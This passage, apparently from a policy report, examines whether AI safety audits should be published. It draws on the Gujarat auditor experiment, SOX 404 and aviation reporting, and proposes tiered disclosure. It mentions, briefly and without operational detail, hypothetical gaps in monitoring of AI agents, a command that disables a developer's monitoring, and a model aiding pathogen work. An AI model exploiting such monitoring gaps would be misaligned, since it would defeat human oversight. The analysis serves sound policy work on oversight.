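| Executives certify | Inference: moderate, if they must read the full report | Inference: weak if they expect no prosecution | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Evidence, indirect: more tips led to more detected violations | Inference: useful only if an independent official receives the tip | Illinois |

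## Does compulsory publication make audits less candid?

Compulsory publication probably makes audits somewhat less candid, mainly because a developer's staff will tell auditors less. But keeping findings secret doesn't make auditors honest. In an experiment in India, auditors who reported to a regulator often falsified their results, and most of the false reporting stopped when researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

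The case against compulsory publication is that it could make audits less candid. Suppose an engineer knows that her company's monitoring software misses some of its internal AI agents. If only a regulator will read the audit, she may explain the problem frankly. If competitors, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers will read it too, the company may send a lawyer to the interview, and she may answer only what the auditor asks. An auditor who wants to be hired again may write that monitoring "could be strengthened" when he means that it failed. The company may also promise less in its next framework to leave less to audit.

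Some published audits look like this. Auditors of large online platforms in the EU mostly checked procedures, and many English councils published accounts on which the auditor gave no opinion, though publicity was not the main reason in either case. The Illinois act also leaves room for narrow audits, because it requires auditors to assess a developer's "internal controls" but barely defines the term (DLA Piper, 2026). If publicity makes the reports vaguer, Illinois officials will learn less from them, as will the public, because officials too receive only the redacted version.

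### When an expert worries about looking competent

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) describes an expert who wants to appear competent. If his employer sees only how his decisions turn out, he does best by following his own evidence. If the employer also sees the decisions, the expert may ignore his evidence and do what a competent expert would be expected to do.

In the paper's numerical example, retold about auditors, half of monitoring systems are sound and half are flawed. Half of auditors are skilled, but neither the auditors nor their readers know which ones. An unskilled auditor's evidence is right half the time. A skilled auditor's evidence is always right about a sound system, but right only half the time about a flawed one. Readers eventually learn whether the system was sound.

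Suppose readers expect auditors to report honestly. If the system proves sound, readers conclude that an auditor who wrote "flawed" is unskilled, and they give one who wrote "sound" a 2 in 3 chance of being skilled. If the system proves flawed, they put that chance at 1 in 2 whichever verdict he gave. Writing "sound" is therefore never worse for his reputation, so auditors stop reporting honestly. They give the same verdict whatever they find, and they are right half the time. If readers could see only whether the auditor had been right, he would follow his evidence and be right five times in eight.

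The model predicts that auditors will conform, which doesn't always mean being lenient. If skilled auditors were instead the ones who never missed a flaw, every auditor would be tempted to report one. Auditors can also remain honest when findings are published if the skilled ones are good enough at recognising both sound and flawed systems. In the example, they would have to recognise a flawed system at least three-quarters of the time.

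This does not easily support confidential audits, because an audit is useless unless someone reads it. A confidential report would keep the findings from the public but still go to the developer, the reader the auditor has most reason to please because it decides whether to hire the auditor again.

The model better supports keeping interviews and drafts private. Prat quotes the US Supreme Court's warning, in the Watergate tapes case, that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The paper also finds that experts are less tempted to conform when others are more likely to learn whether the experts were right. That is a problem for AI audits, because a flawed monitoring system could run for years before an accident exposed the flaw.

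### What aviation keeps private

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for pilots to report mistakes, but they were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, therefore began collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details. The FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it in another way. These protections don't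 cover crimes or accidents.

Aviation workers have filed more than two million reports. Nobody knows how many they would have filed without the protections, but the FAA's unsuccessful first attempt to collect reports suggests that it mattered who received the reports.

NASA publishes the substance of reports in a searchable public database without identifying their sources. This would be harder for AI companies, because there are so few that readers could often guess which one a report described. The approach could still work for what employees tell an auditor, who could publish the finding about unmonitored agents without revealing which engineer explained it.

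Audit rules could also follow the example of accident investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board names the airline and publishes its conclusions, but federal law stops plaintiffs from using those conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A similar rule for AI audits would remove one reason to fear publication without hiding anything from readers. However, people with good claims would have to prove the same facts some other way.

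Banking shows what can go wrong when candid findings stay private. American bank examiners' reports are confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's later review. The examiners had identified many of the problems, but depositors and investors couldn't see the findings or press the bank to act. (Publishing them might also have started the run on the bank sooner, which is one reason examiners keep them private.)

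### Companies that admitted a weakness

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American listed companies to publish an annual assessment of their internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on these controls. Companies must disclose any material weakness, the most serious kind of control flaw.

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined companies that later had to correct their published accounts and had identifiable weaknesses when they made the original errors. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness at the time. The others had said their controls were effective, and the share that reported weaknesses fell over the years.

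Some companies had probably not noticed the weakness, since it is easier to see once the accounts have proved wrong. But large companies, companies that needed outside capital and companies that paid their auditors more for other services were less likely to report one. Companies were more likely to report one if they had recently changed auditors or managers, or if their auditors had put in more effort. Rice and Weber caution that the results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a correction of their accounts.

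In a follow-up study, Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined whether companies faced consequences for not reporting weaknesses. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, they studied 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a weakness beforehand, and another 314 admitted one only when they made the correction.

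The companies that had reported early fared worse. The SEC was about 6% more likely to take action against them, shareholders were 5 to 10% more likely to bring a class action, and the companies were 15 to 26% more likely to replace top managers. The researchers controlled for the size of the error, the stock market's reaction and other factors. They suggest that a company that has admitted a weakness can't plausibly claim later that it didn't know about it.

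These studies show that a duty to publish doesn't guarantee candour, but every company in them had to report publicly, so they don't show that confidential reports would have been more candid. Confidentiality would remove only part of the penalty for honesty. The SEC could act on an admission in a confidential report as easily as on a public one, and shareholders who sued might obtain the report in court. The same could happen in Illinois, where a developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

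It would be better to penalise developers more heavily for lapses they conceal than for lapses they admit. Illinois sets the same maximum penalty for breaking a framework whether or not the developer told its auditor about the lapse. Legislators could lower the maximum for disclosed lapses and raise it for concealed ones. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would reward verifiers for candour in much the same way.

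### Who picks and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution board. As formal safeguards, the board recertified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

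Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. They applied new rules to a random half of 473 factories for two years. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

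Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms.

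The factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

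The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules also depend on each other. If factories can replace their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and if nobody checks the readings, a factory can bribe its assigned auditor.

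The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence against the idea that confidential audits are naturally candid. Gujarat's auditors wrote for a regulator, and much of what they reported was false. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment, so a defender of confidentiality could argue that it was unusually frightening. But any regulator with the power to act on a bad AI audit would give developers some reason to fear it.

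In both years, about 30% of the factories under the new rules submitted no audit, about the same share as under the old rules. Independent auditors can make reports more truthful, but a legislature still needs some way to get the reports published.

A pollution reading is also easier to check than an AI audit, because a second team can take another sample from the same chimney. A second team could check some findings in an AI audit the same way, by drawing its own sample of agents' records and counting how many the monitoring missed. It would have more trouble checking a judgment about whether safety managers had enough authority, because two honest auditors might disagree.

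### The AI laws resemble Gujarat's old system

| System | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Pollution board, mostly on paper |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Engineering colleges repeat a fifth of readings |
| Illinois act | Developer | Developer | No official named |
| New York bill | Developer, from an accredited list after 2028 | Developer | State office can revoke accreditation |
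| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Under Secretary can revoke a licence |

The Illinois rules on auditors' fees and financial interests would cover outright bribes, but an auditor may still be lenient to win next year's contract. New York's accreditation and the federal licences would help more. However, Gujarat also certified its auditors and threatened to strike them off, and those threats did little while hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

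Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a public body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would be rated and assigned to developers, so developers would not choose their own. A levy on large developers could pay for the audits. Random assignment would be harder to arrange while there are so few qualified auditors.

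Maurice Chiodo worries that evaluators who work in a developer's offices will grow fond of the people they audit, and changing who pays them wouldn't prevent that. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment spent about three days a year at each factory, so the experiment offers little guidance on evaluators who stay for months.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Some findings would be dangerous to publish in full even if everyone involved were honest. An auditor might discover a command that switches off a developer's monitoring, or find that a model can help with an especially hard step in making a pathogen. Publishing the command or the step could cause the kind of harm the audit is supposed to prevent.

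Security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish the details later, since the flaw is no longer dangerous once the company has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix them. Without a deadline, a company could put off both the repair and the embarrassment of publication.

The pathogen finding may never become safe to publish in full. Even after the developer has restricted its model, someone planning an attack could use the details to get the same help from another model.

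Tiered disclosure is meant to handle both cases. Officials get the full report immediately, the public gets the conclusions, and the technical details are published if and when it is safe to do so. In the monitoring case, the public report could say that the developer left some agents unmonitored for four months, that this broke its framework, and whether it had fixed the flaw. The command would stay private until the flaw was fixed. In the pathogen case, the public report could say that the model had crossed a danger threshold and describe the safeguards in general terms, but the details might stay secret indefinitely.

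Under the PCAOB's rule, a firm that fixes a problem within 12 months can keep the criticism private permanently. Tiered disclosure, by contrast, delays the details but still tells the public that something went wrong. A short delay may be reasonable even for the conclusion if the flaw hasn't been fixed, since disclosing a gap in monitoring gives attackers a reason to look for it.

Giving officials the full report creates another copy that someone could steal or leak. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can examine sensitive systems more securely at the developer's offices than remotely. Officials could likewise read the most dangerous pages there, without taking a copy away.

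### What is a conclusion worth without its evidence?

Readers who see only a conclusion have to trust the auditor, and the Gujarat experiment gives a rough idea of how reliable such conclusions are. Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as compliant, but only about 56% of the repeat readings were within the limit. Even if auditors never wrongly accused a clean factory, only about 66% of the readings they called compliant really were. A reader who knew only the overall rate would have put the chance at 56%, so an auditor's report of compliance raised it by about 10 percentage points.

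Under the new rules, about 62% of readings were within the limit and auditors reported about 67% as compliant, so by the same calculation at most 92% of the readings they reported as compliant were correct. A reader who saw only the word "compliant" couldn't have told which kind of auditor wrote it.

An unfavourable audit conclusion is easier to believe without the evidence than a favourable one, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has little reason to invent problems. But outside experts would still need the evidence to judge how serious a problem was or whether the proposed repair would work.

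Readers could make better use of a bare conclusion if they knew how closely the auditor had looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for this purpose. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They also recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, since a company may change its model within weeks of the audit.

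However, a label can't replace having an official read the full report. Under the upper tier of the FRONTIER Act, the public could be somewhat reassured that an official had it. In Illinois, a favourable summary might be based on passages that no official has seen and that were written by an auditor the developer chose.
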